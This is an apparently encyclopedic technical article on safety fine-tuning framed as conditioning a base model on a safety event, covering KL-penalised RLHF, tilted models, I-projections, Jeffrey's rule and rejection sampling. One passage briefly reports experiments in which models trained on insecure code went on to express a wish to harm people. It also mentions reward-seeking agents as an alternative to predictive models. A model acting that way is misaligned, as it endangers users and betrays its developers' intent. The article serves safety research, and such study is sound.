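# Safety fine-tuning as conditioning a base model on a safety event

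## What the conditioning claim says

Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers give a pretrained language model so that it refuses harmful requests or answers them harmlessly. Several researchers have described it as conditioning, in the sense used in probability theory. In their account, the pretrained model already assigns a probability to every possible answer, and fine-tuning removes the unsafe answers and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. If this were exactly true, one could work out the safe model from the pretrained model and a rule that marks answers as safe. How well the account describes real models depends largely on which of several claims one means by "conditioning".

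### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the three-token answer has probability 0.09. The model therefore implicitly assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x, written a(y|x).

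Pretraining sets these probabilities. Developers adjust the model's parameters to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to state governors, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, named Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both outputs contain the right name, so the visible effect of fine-tuning in this case is mainly a change in which continuation is likely.

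In an example from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), a prompt has five possible answers, with base-model probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Suppose the first three are safe. They make up the safety event S, and the base model gives a safe answer with probability A = 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.50. Conditioning on S divides the probability of each answer in S by A and sets the others to zero, so the five probabilities become 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. The second answer is still 2.2 times as likely as the first. This new distribution is the conditioned model, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Its support, the set of answers with more than zero probability, has shrunk from five answers to three.

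Researchers measure how far a model has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q||p) is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q, and it depends on the order of q and p. If q is the conditioned model and p is the base model, every answer that q can produce has doubled in probability, so KL(q||p) is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. KL(p||q) is infinite, because half of the base model's samples are unsafe answers, to which the conditioned model gives zero probability. The two values can also differ when both are finite. If the conditioned model still gave the two unsafe answers 1% each, KL(q||p) would be 0.60 and KL(p||q) would be 1.27.

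For a model π in training and its target p, the reverse KL is KL(π||p) and the forward KL is KL(p||π). When the target is the conditioned model, the model that leaks 2% has a forward KL of 0.02 and an infinite reverse KL.

Many other distributions are also perfectly safe. One always gives the first answer, but its divergence from the base model, KL(q||a), is log 10, or 2.30. The conditioned model has the smallest such divergence of any perfectly safe distribution, so it is the natural candidate for "the base model made safe and otherwise left alone".

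### How developers fine-tune

Lambert divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on a small set of good demonstrations, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests. About 1,000 prompts and responses can be enough for it to achieve gains that compete with those of more elaborate methods, according to Korbak (2024) in *Aligning language models with human preferences*.

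Preference fine-tuning usually begins with a reward model. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train the reward model to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer an annotator will pick. Equal scores make either choice equally likely, while a 2-point lead means the annotator should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Human verdicts are noisy, and Korbak cites two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. The score is therefore a proxy for what people want. Safety training always needs a judge of this kind, whether a reward model, a classifier or a person, to stand in for the event S.

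In the reinforcement learning step, the model produces answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is

average of r(y) over the model's answers − β · KL(π||reference model).

The second term is the KL penalty. Its weight β sets how much the reward must increase to justify a given departure from the reference model. Theoretical work mostly uses the base model as the reference. In practice, the reference is often a supervised fine-tuned model, so the penalty keeps the trained model close to that model's distribution rather than to the base distribution a.

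Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a KL penalty is still the usual starting point for safety research. *BSO* (2026), for example, treats safety training as maximising reward with a KL penalty under a safety constraint, using data in which each answer is labelled safe or unsafe. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned score with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Dymetman analyses this setting, but the same mathematics applies to any yes/no verdict, including whether an answer is safe.

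### Where the idea came from

KL penalties came before the theory. Jaques and colleagues used them in 2017 on models that generated melodies and organic molecules, and Ziegler and colleagues applied them to language models in 2019. The penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its pretrained state in pursuit of reward. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, instead began by defining the ideal distribution. They required it to meet stated constraints, for instance that every text concern sports or that half of all texts mention a female character, and chose the qualifying distribution with the least KL divergence from the pretrained model. When each constraint is a yes/no condition on a single text, the solution is the conditioned model, which multiplies each text's pretrained probability by 1 if the text meets the conditions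 and by 0 if it doesn't, then rescales. This formula can't be sampled directly token by token, so they trained a copy of GPT-2 to approximate it, using the forward KL.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that ordinary RLHF does much the same thing. For them, the pretrained model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the optimum of the penalised objective is the posterior. This posterior, also called the tilted model, is the pretrained model reweighted by exp(reward/β). Training is then variational inference, which searches the distributions the network can represent for one close to the posterior. The algebra holds even if one objects to calling it Bayesian.

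They also described what they thought goes wrong without the penalty. If one answer scores highest, the model that maximises average reward gives that answer every time. Neither a better reward nor a more thorough search would help, since even a perfect reward has this optimum. In their view, the penalty preserves variety and fluency. They pointed out that the method of Khalifa and colleagues works well with divergence minimisation and no reward maximisation, whereas reward maximisation alone degenerates.

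Dymetman makes a small correction to the diagnosis for yes/no rewards. Every distribution confined to S earns the maximum average reward of 1, so the model with one stock answer ties with the conditioned model. Maximizing reward alone therefore allows collapse but doesn't require it, and the penalty breaks the tie in favor of the conditioned model.

None of this establishes that a trained network reaches the posterior. Korbak and colleagues distinguished two ways to fail, choosing the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) named the bolder idea the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". It holds that RLHF yields a predictive model implementing some conditional of the pretrained distribution rather than, for example, an agent that pursues reward. They judged it plausible but uncertain.

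### Three claims

In his thesis, Korbak distinguishes the statement that RLHF implements conditioning in the limit from the hypothesis that models trained in practice are best seen as conditional models. The hypothesis itself runs together what a model does on the prompts it was trained on and what it does elsewhere. Pulling these apart leaves three claims of rising strength:

1. The training objective has the conditioned model, or something near it, as its optimum.
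2. The trained model comes close to that optimum.
3. The model's behaviour on new prompts, and after further training, follows from its being a conditioned model.

Claim 1 is mathematical, and one can test it by reading the objective. In its favour, Dymetman proves that with a yes/no reward and the base model as reference, the optimum tends to the conditioned model as β goes to 0. At any positive β, a little probability stays on unsafe answers, which is why the claim includes the words "something near it". An objective of a different form would count against the claim. A graded reward changes the proportions among safe answers. A reference model other than the base model shifts the optimum towards a conditioned version of that reference. Without a penalty, the objective has no tie-break between models that give only safe answers, and Dymetman notes that some recent work on long reasoning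 drops the penalty.

Such departures may matter less than they seem to. Hubinger and colleagues point to experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty produced no more true reward than stopping training at the same KL distance. They suspect that implicit restraints have a similar effect, though they do not believe the formal result applies to them.

Claim 2 has to be tested by measurement, and a low rate of unsafe answers is not enough to support it. In the five-answer example, suppose one model gives safe answers 93% of the time, in exactly the proportions the conditioned model gives them. Another gives safe answers 98% of the time, but 88% of its answers are the third one. The total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) from the conditioned model is 0.07 for the 93% model and 0.54 for the 98% model. Yet when β is small enough, the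 penalised objective ranks the 98% model higher, because the difference in safety outweighs everything else.

Evidence for claim 2 would therefore have to show that the fine-tuned model gives few unsafe answers and that the relative frequencies of its safe answers match the base model's. Mode collapse, where a model concentrates on a few answers although the base model had many acceptable ones, is evidence against the claim. Dymetman gives two reasons to doubt that fine-tuning will produce the conditioned model. The network may be unable to represent it, and even if it can, gradient-based training may converge to a different model.

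Claim 3 matters most for safety, and the theorems support it least. The objective averages over training prompts, so it does not directly constrain answers to kinds of prompts that never appeared in training. Any prediction about those answers depends on how the network generalises. The claim would gain support if filtering the base model's answers to unfamiliar prompts predicted the fine-tuned model's answers to the same prompts. It would lose support if unsafe answers reappeared whenever prompts differed from those in training, or if the model behaved like the reward-seeking agent that Hubinger and colleagues describe as the alternative.

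*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes a proposal related to claim 3, that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learned to simulate in pretraining. Some of the evidence comes from other researchers' experiments, in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what the code implies about the character who writes it, though they are unsure how complete their account is. The results fit the general idea that fine-tuning selects from what pretraining supplied. They fit answer-by-answer conditioning less well, because restricting the answers to coding prompts implies nothing about the answers to other questions.

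The conditioning view makes a sharper prediction about further training. Korbak describes successive rounds of training as layers, where the posterior of one round is the prior of the next. Conditioning cannot restore an answer whose probability is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. An exactly conditioned model would therefore stay safe under any number of further conditions. If harmful answers return after later training on harmless material, then either the earlier training had only made them rare, which is a shortfall under claim 2, or the later training is not conditioning, and claim 3 fails.

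## The base model conditioned on a safety event

Take a single prompt x and drop it from the notation. When A, the base model's probability of a safe answer, is greater than zero, the conditioned model is

a(y|S) = a(y)/A if y is in S, and 0 otherwise.

S and A both change with the prompt. A may be close to 1 for a question about baking bread and far lower for a request for help with a poisoning. If A were zero, there would be no probability to rescale. This doesn't happen with standard language models, because they give every token, and therefore every finite answer, a nonzero probability.

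For two safe answers y and y′, the factor A cancels, so a(y|S)/a(y′|S) = a(y)/a(y′). Groups of safe answers also keep their proportions, so if a third of the base model's safe answers to a prompt are refusals, a third of the conditioned model's answers are too. Conditioning on safety alone does not make a model helpful, because the rest may be evasions, jokes or text barely related to the question, since a base model produces these harmless answers too.

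No other fully safe distribution keeps all these proportions, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out for constraints on text in general. If a fully safe distribution q keeps them all, then q(y) = c·a(y) on S for a single constant c, and these probabilities add up to 1 only when c = 1/A.

### The cost of complete safety

That the conditioned model is also the closest fully safe distribution to the base model takes only a few lines to prove. Let q be any distribution that produces only answers in S. Then

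KL(q||a) = −log A + KL(q||a(·|S)).

Every answer that q can produce is safe, and for safe answers a(y) = A·a(y|S), so log[q(y)/a(y)] = log[q(y)/a(y|S)] − log A. Averaging both sides over samples from q gives the identity.

The term −log A is the same for every q. The other term is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the conditioned model. A completely safe model therefore has a KL divergence of at least −log A from the base model, and only the conditioned model achieves that minimum.

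In the earlier five-answer example, the minimum loss is 0.69. The model that always gives the first answer has a loss 1.61 higher, and this excess is its divergence from the conditioned model. A model that gives the three safe answers equally often has a loss of about 0.75, only 0.05 above the minimum.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the identity to the choice of training data for restoring safety to a reasoning model, the "student". Developers can train the student on safe answers from another model, the "teacher", or on the student's own safe answers. The teacher usually gives safe answers in different proportions than the student does, and the term KL(q||a(·|S)) measures the extra departure from the original student that this causes. A teacher of the same size as the student can cause it too.

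The minimum cost depends only on how often the base model is already safe:

| A | Cost −log A (natural logarithm) | Cost in bits | Factor 1/A by which each safe answer gains | Total variation distance 1 − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.15 | 1.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 3.32 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 9.97 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

The KL divergence from the base model is log(1/A), so it grows slowly as A shrinks. Reducing A from 0.1 to 0.001 makes safe answers a hundred times rarer under the base model but only triples the divergence. The total variation distance, 1 − A, changes little over the same range, because conditioning already moves nine tenths of the probability at A = 0.1.

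The total variation distance limits how much conditioning can change performance on ordinary prompts. Lee and colleagues show that conditioning changes the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct, by at most 1 − A. If a base model answers an arithmetic question safely 99% of the time, conditioning changes its accuracy on that question by at most one percentage point. The bound applies to the conditioned model itself, and a trained network that doesn't match that model exactly may lose more accuracy.

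### When projection is conditioning

Csiszar (1975) developed the general theory of such minimisations in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The I-projection of a onto a convex set is the member q with the smallest KL(q||a). The name comes from an analogy with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane, with KL divergence in place of squared distance.

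A convex set has at most one I-projection, because if two members tied for the minimum divergence from a, an even mixture of them would be closer to a. An I-projection exists if the set is also closed (in total variation distance) and has at least one member at finite divergence from a. The set of fully safe distributions meets these conditions because mixtures and limits of safe distributions are safe, and the conditioned model has finite divergence −log A from a.

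Csiszar also proved a counterpart of Pythagoras' theorem. If p is the I-projection of a onto the set, then every q in the set satisfies KL(q||a) ≥ KL(q||p) + KL(p||a). The two sides are equal when the set is defined by fixing the averages of finitely many functions. "Always in S" is such a constraint, since it fixes at 1 the average of a function that is 1 on safe answers and 0 on unsafe ones. With p = a(·|S), the theorem becomes the identity above.

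Most constraints lead to a projection that is not a conditioned distribution. Suppose a developer wants answers to average 100 words. By Csiszar's result, the projection multiplies each answer's probability by exp(t × length) and rescales, with t chosen to produce that average. This removes no answers, but it changes the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers of different lengths. The projection is a conditioned distribution when the constraint requires only that certain answers have zero probability.

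The order of the arguments matters as well. Minimising KL(a||q) instead would select nothing, since it is infinite for every fully safe q.

### Safe with probability μ

Real models sometimes give unsafe answers. A more realistic constraint is that q gives a safe answer with probability μ, where μ lies between A and 1. Write U for the set of unsafe answers. The divergence then splits into a part for the total probability of S and a part for the proportions within each set:

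KL(q||a) = μ log(μ/A) + (1−μ) log((1−μ)/(1−A)) + μ KL(q(·|S)||a(·|S)) + (1−μ) KL(q(·|U)||a(·|U)).

The two logarithmic terms depend only on μ and A. The two KL terms are zero exactly when q keeps the base model's proportions among safe answers and among unsafe ones. The I-projection is therefore

μ a(·|S) + (1−μ) a(·|U).

Dymetman derives the same distributions differently, as the tilted models for a yes/no reward. With μ = 0.9, the five answers in the example have probabilities 0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05 and 0.05. The divergence from the base model is 0.37, compared with 0.64 for μ = 0.99 and 0.69 for complete safety. The divergence rises faster as safety increases, at a rate that grows without limit as μ approaches 1, but it never exceeds −log A.

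Under this projection, the unsafe answers that remain should appear in the same proportions to one another as in the base model, only less often. If training removed one kind of harmful answer almost completely and barely affected another, the model would have moved further from the base model than its overall safety rate required.

Philosophers know the formula as Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for evidence that leaves a person less than certain. Someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may become 70% confident that it is green without ruling out blue. Ordinary conditioning needs an event that has definitely occurred, and here there is none. Jeffrey's rule divides the possibilities into exclusive cases E₁, E₂ and so on, gives the cases their new probabilities P′, and leaves the probabilities within each case alone:

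P′(B) = P(B|E₁)P′(E₁) + P(B|E₂)P′(E₂) + …

This is the projection above, with "safe" and "unsafe" as the cases and μ as the new probability of "safe". When μ = 1, it becomes ordinary conditioning.

Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, state that the rule is valid only if the new evidence leaves every probability conditional on a case unchanged. In one of their examples, three trials each give 0 or 1, and the order of the results carries no information. The cases are the possible numbers of ones. Evidence about that number can change the probabilities of the cases, but it gives no reason to favour 001 over 100. For a language model, the condition means that safety fine-tuning must not favour one safe answer over another. Annotators who prefer a polite refusal to a curt one would violate the condition.

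### Where minimum divergence is disputed

Minimum relative entropy updating means choosing, from the distributions that satisfy a constraint, the one closest to the original in KL divergence, which is also called relative entropy. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes it as a generalisation of Jeffrey's rule, which itself generalises conditioning. Peter Williams (1980) argued that it was the correct general principle for changing one's probabilities. In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, van Fraassen (1981) found the case attractive because the principle agrees with the accepted rules where they apply and seems to keep people from adding assumptions that their evidence does not support, but he also gave an example that made him doubt it.

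Private Judy Benjamin is lost during war games. Her patrol is equally likely to be in friendly Blue territory or enemy Red territory, and within each territory it is equally likely to be in the Headquarters area or the Second Company area. Her headquarters radios that it does not know which territory she is in, but that if she is in Red territory, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters area. Minimizing relative entropy raises the probability of Blue from 0.5 to 0.532, with 0.351 for Red Headquarters and 0.117 for Red Second Company, even though the message seems to contain no information about whether she is in Blue territory.

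The divergence formula explains the shift toward Blue. The message forces an uneven split within Red territory, which adds divergence in proportion to the total probability of Red. Moving some probability to Blue reduces this divergence by more than the move itself adds. A more extreme message causes a larger shift. With 7/8 in place of 3/4, the probability of Blue is about 0.58.

Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, raise the further difficulty that any odds other than even increase the probability that Judy is in friendly (Blue) territory. If she knew beforehand that she would hear uneven odds, she could become more confident of being there before hearing the radio message.

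Williams replied with the limiting case, in which the message gives probability 1 to the Headquarters area within Red and so simply rules out Red Second Company. Ordinary conditioning then raises Blue to 2/3, and the minimum relative entropy answers approach the same value as the probability in the message approaches 1. A rule that left Blue at 1/2 for every lower probability would have to either jump to 2/3 at probability 1 or contradict conditioning there.

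Grove and Halpern keep Judy's probability for Blue at 1/2 by conditioning in a larger space. They treat the message as a true report of what headquarters believes, give Judy probabilities over what those beliefs might be, and condition on the report. They accept that the answer depends on assumptions about which messages headquarters could have sent, and they doubt that any mechanical rule can replace thinking about where the information came from. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2011) argue that Jeffrey's rule can handle the case with a different measure of distance. Lukits (2014) argues in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* that an intuitive approach supports the minimum relative entropy answer.

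The dispute doesn't affect the requirement "always safe", since both sides accept conditioning on an event that is given probability 1. It also doesn't affect "safe with probability μ" as long as the condition of Diaconis and Zabell holds. Judy's problem would arise if a developer set a conditional requirement, for example that 95% of the answers that discuss a certain drug include a warning. Suppose half of the base model's answers discuss the drug and half of those include a warning. The I-projection that meets the requirement also lowers the share of answers that discuss the drug from 50% to about 38%. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the developer wanted the drug discussed as often as before.

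### Drawing until an answer is safe

One can sample the conditioned model exactly, without any training, by rejection sampling, which means drawing answers from the base model until one is safe and keeping that one. The probability of producing a safe answer y on draw k is (1−A)^(k−1)·a(y), since the first k−1 draws must all be unsafe. Summing over k gives a(y)/A, the conditioned probability of y.

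The expected number of draws is 1/A, which the table above lists as the factor by which the probability of each safe answer is multiplied. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, state that A is the acceptance rate of the sampler and that the divergence of the conditioned model from the base model is minus the logarithm of A. A divergence of 6.908 therefore corresponds to 1,000 draws on average. The number of draws varies a good deal, and when A is 0.001 there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 contain no safe answer.

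The fraction of these sampled base-model answers that pass the check is an estimate of A. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) need this quantity for each problem in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, where they train theorem-proving models towards a conditioned target, using a proof checker instead of a safety judge.

Token masking only approximates the conditioned model. Instead of discarding whole answers, it removes each token after which no safe answer is possible, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. Suppose a base model begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Sorry", and that 10% of the "Sure" answers and 90% of the "Sorry" answers are safe. The conditioned model begins with "Sure" 10% of the time. Token masking still begins with "Sure" half the time, because a safe continuation is possible after either word, and then forces the rest of the answer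 to be safe.

To get the proportions right, a sampler must multiply each token's probability by the chance that an answer continuing from it will end up safe, then rescale. Computing that chance exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all safe continuations, and there are far too many. Checking a complete answer is much easier, so rejection sampling draws complete answers and discards the unsafe ones, which avoids the sum but wastes draws.

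Another way to save draws is to sample from a different model b that is safe more often, and filter its answers. The output is then b(·|S), which may differ from a(·|S). Kim and colleagues use the Pythagorean identity to separate the two effects:

KL(a(·|S)||b) = KL(a(·|S)||b(·|S)) − log b(S).

The first term on the right measures the error in the proportions, and the second is the logarithm of the expected number of draws. If b is close to the conditioned model in this sense, sampling from b is fast and accurate.

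Lee and colleagues obtain such a b from the original model by placing an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt. Filtering b's answers gives exactly a(·|S) only if the instruction multiplies the probability of every safe answer by the same factor. An instruction that makes refusals ten times as likely without changing the probability of harmless jokes saves many draws, but it gives refusals ten times the weight relative to jokes that they have in a(·|S).

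## What training with a KL penalty aims at

Rejection sampling draws answers exactly from the conditioned model's distribution, but it wastes the draws it rejects. Developers prefer a network that gives such answers on the first attempt, and they usually train one by maximising reward minus a KL penalty. The conditioned model does not appear in that objective, so finding the distribution that maximises it takes some algebra.

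### From reward to target

Take one prompt, with the base model a as the reference model. The objective gives any distribution q the value

J(q) = average of r(y) over q − β KL(q||a).

Write λ for 1/β, and define the tilted model as

p(y) = a(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of a(y) exp(λ r(y)) over all answers.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit. Since log p(y) = log a(y) + λ r(y) − log Z, the divergence of q from the tilted model is

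KL(q||p) = KL(q||a) − λ × (average of r over q) + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q||p).

The term β log Z is the same for every q, and KL(q||p) is zero only when q = p. The tilted model is therefore the unique optimum, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z.

Dymetman points out that the same equation applies when the model can represent only some distributions, as with a network of fixed size. The best of these distributions is the one with the smallest KL(π||p), the reverse KL to the tilted model. Maximising penalised reward and minimising this divergence also lead to the same training steps, because their gradients differ only by a constant factor. Kruszewski and colleagues show this for yes/no rewards.

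In the earlier five-answer example, if the three safe answers each have a reward of 1, the two unsafe ones have a reward of 0, and β is 0.455, the tilted model is the 90% safe I-projection from that example. Its value is 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the conditioned model and 0.50 for the base model. A model that always gives the first answer has a value of −0.05 because its penalty exceeds its reward.

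The conditioned model scores lower here than the tilted model, although it is perfectly safe. Training algorithms often fold the penalty into the reward, so that an answer gets r(y) − β log(π(y)/a(y)). Under the tilted model, every answer gets the same amount. A safe answer is 1.8 times as likely as in the base model and gets 1 − 0.455 × log 1.8 = 0.73. An unsafe answer is a fifth as likely as in the base model and gets 0 − 0.455 × log 0.2, also 0.73. The bonus for being rarer than in the base model makes up for the missing reward, so training does not push the model to remove the remaining unsafe answers.

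The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it to statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and to control theory work by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### The formulas for a safe/unsafe reward

With a reward of 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones, Z is 1 − A + A exp(λ), where A is the base model's probability of a safe answer. Adding up the tilted probabilities of the safe answers gives the tilted model's probability of a safe answer:

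μ(λ) = A exp(λ) / (1 − A + A exp(λ)).

The relation is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of a safe answer divided by the probability of an unsafe one:

μ/(1−μ) = exp(λ) × A/(1−A).

At the optimum, then, training has multiplied the odds of a safe answer by exp(λ), whatever they were at the start. The proportions within each group stay as they were, so this is the distribution that Jeffrey's rule gives, with β now determining μ. Solving for λ gives the strength of training that a desired safety rate requires:

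λ(μ) = log(μ/(1−μ)) + log((1−A)/A).

The divergence from the base model at that rate is the minimum found earlier:

κ(μ) = μ log(μ/A) + (1−μ) log((1−μ)/(1−A)).

Suppose the base model answers a prompt safely 10% of the time, so A = 0.1. The table gives the divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Safe answers, μ | λ | β = 1/λ | Factor exp(λ) on the odds | Divergence κ in nats |
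|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 9 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.23 | 81 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 6.8 | 0.15 | 891 | 2.22 |
| 0.999 | 9.1 | 0.11 | 8,991 | 2.29 |
| 1 (conditioned model) | infinite | 0 | infinite | 2.30 |

Once unsafe answers are rare, making them ten times rarer requires increasing λ by about 2.3 but hardly changes the divergence. Going from 99.9% safe to completely safe would add only 0.01 nats, yet no finite λ achieves it. Training stops where a little more safety would raise the penalty by as much as it raises the reward. At that point λ equals the slope of κ, which grows without limit as μ approaches 1.

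The effect of a given β depends on A, the fraction of the base model's answers that are safe. To reach 90% safe answers, β must be 0.23 when A is 0.1 and 0.46 when A is 0.5, while a base model that is already 90% safe needs no training. Dymetman therefore suggests that developers choose a target fraction μ of safe answers, estimate A by judging a batch of base-model answers, and calculate β from μ and A.

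That works for one prompt, but training uses one β for many prompts with different values of A, so the optimum is least safe on the prompts where the base model was least safe. For example, a λ of 4.4 raises the safety rate from 10% to 90% on one prompt and from 90% to 99.9% on another, but only from 0.1% to 7.5% on a third.

A developer can also set a budget for the KL divergence from the reference model, instead of fixing β, and maximise reward within it. Mroueh (2024) studies this problem in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. The optimum is again a tilted model, with λ set by the budget. In the example, a budget of 1.76 nats gives 90% safe answers. With a yes/no reward and a budget of exactly −log A, or 2.30 nats, the conditioned model is the only completely safe distribution allowed. A larger budget allows several, all with the same reward.

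### What happens as β goes to zero

The tilted model gives a safe answer y the probability μ·a(y|S), which is the conditioned probability scaled down by μ, and it spreads the remaining 1 − μ over unsafe answers. As β shrinks, λ grows and μ approaches 1. Dymetman compares the two models in four ways:

- The probability of each single answer converges to its conditioned value, a(y)/A for safe answers and zero for unsafe ones.
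- The total variation distance is 1 − μ, so it goes to zero.
- The forward KL, KL(a(·|S)||p), averages the logarithm of a(y|S)/(μ·a(y|S)) over safe answers. It equals −log μ, which also goes to zero.
- The reverse KL, KL(p||a(·|S)), is infinite for every positive β, because the tilted model gives some probability to answers that the conditioned model rules out.

When μ is 0.999, the total variation distance and the forward KL are both about 0.001, so a single answer is almost no evidence of which model produced it. A thousand answers to the same prompt are stronger evidence, since the tilted model has a 63% chance of giving at least one unsafe answer and the conditioned model never gives one. The reverse KL is infinite because unsafe answers are possible under the tilted model, however rare, and impossible under the conditioned model. This is true for every positive β.

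Letting β approach zero also differs from setting it to zero. At zero, the tie-break described earlier disappears. At any positive β, the conditioned model still scores higher than other completely safe distributions, though its lead shrinks with β. In the five-answer example, it leads the model with one stock answer by 1.61β. At β = 0.01 this is 0.016, equivalent to less than two percentage points of safety. A model that keeps the base model's proportions but gives 2% unsafe answers then scores 0.974, slightly below the stock-answer model's 0.977.

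This does not change the optimum, which is still the tilted model, but it matters when a network cannot represent that model or training does not find it. Kruszewski and colleagues note that the reward increasingly dominates the gradient as β falls. In a toy experiment by Dymetman, a small β led to a model that nearly always gave the same answer.

With a graded reward, the trained model approaches the base model conditioned on the highest-scoring answers as λ grows, and these may be a small part of the safe ones. Suppose the judge gives the first answer 1, the other two safe answers 0.9 and the unsafe ones 0. At λ = 10, the unsafe answers have a combined probability of about 0.01%, and the first answer has 40%, compared with 20% in the conditioned model. At λ = 50, the first answer has 97%. Most of the gain in safety comes at low λ, and raising λ further mainly shifts probability between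 acceptable answers whose scores differ only slightly.

### Why reverse-KL training cannot target the conditioned model

Although the conditioned model is the limit of the tilted models, minimising KL(π||a(·|S)) directly fails because the divergence is infinite whenever π gives any unsafe answer a positive probability. Standard language models give every answer a positive probability, so the divergence is infinite for all of them, and the objective cannot rank a model that is unsafe once in a billion answers above one that is unsafe half the time.

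This objective would give safe answers a reward of 0 and unsafe answers a reward of minus infinity. If the model can give any unsafe answer, however unlikely, its average reward is minus infinity. Changing β doesn't help, because any positive multiple of infinity is infinite. Training by reverse KL therefore has to target a tilted model at some positive β instead.

The forward KL, KL(a(·|S)||π), does not have this problem, because it averages only over answers that the conditioned model can give, and a standard network gives each of them nonzero probability. The only part that depends on the network is the average of log π(y) over safe base-model answers. One can therefore minimise the forward KL by drawing answers from the base model, discarding the unsafe ones and continuing ordinary next-token training on the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues identify this method, rejection sampling fine-tuning,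 as a special case of forward-KL training.

This method targets the conditioned model but penalises errors differently. The earlier model that put 2% of its probability on unsafe answers had a forward KL of only 0.02. A model that is never unsafe can have a far larger forward KL if it gives a particular safe answer almost no probability. The forward KL therefore penalises lost variety heavily and remaining harm lightly, which is an awkward tradeoff for safety training.

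### Limits on harm

Developers often state a safety requirement as a limit, such as "at most 1% of answers may be harmful", instead of choosing β. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, look for the distribution closest to the reference model whose average harm c(y) is no more than b. The standard technique, due to Lagrange, replaces the limit with a price λ on harm. One minimises

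KL(q||a) + λ × (average of c over q − b)

and adjusts λ until the solution just meets the limit. Apart from a constant and a factor of −β, this is the penalised objective J with harm as a negative reward and β = 1/λ. The solution therefore has the same exponential form, a(y) exp(−λ c(y))/Z. If harm is 1 for unsafe answers and 0 for safe ones, the solution is exactly the tilted model for a safe/unsafe reward. The multiplier λ is the same λ as before, except that the limit now determines it. If the reference model already meets the limit, λ is zero and nothing changes.

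Mohri and colleagues turn this into a training procedure. The model produces answers and receives −λ c(y) as its reward. After each round, λ rises if the measured harm was above the limit and falls if it was below, but never below zero. They interpret such methods as steering a model towards the closest safe distribution. Their argument for this is mathematical. Their language-model experiments concern consistency on mathematics and trivia questions and do not test the safety procedure.

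Most developers want helpful answers as well as safe ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, maximise a helpfulness reward r with a KL penalty, subject to a limit on average harm. To keep λ for 1/β, write η for the price of harm in units of helpfulness. The optimum is

ref(y) exp((r(y) − η c(y))/β) / Z,

where ref is the reference model. When all answers are equally helpful, η/β does the work of λ. Average harm never rises as η rises, so a simple search finds the right price: try a value, measure the harm, and move up or down. Chittepu and colleagues estimate it from a small set of prompts and use r − ηc to choose among several sampled answers, without retraining the model.

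The proof assumes that some distribution does strictly better than the limit. A limit of zero harm breaks that assumption, since no distribution can have less than zero harm. This is the case in which complete safety required an infinite λ.

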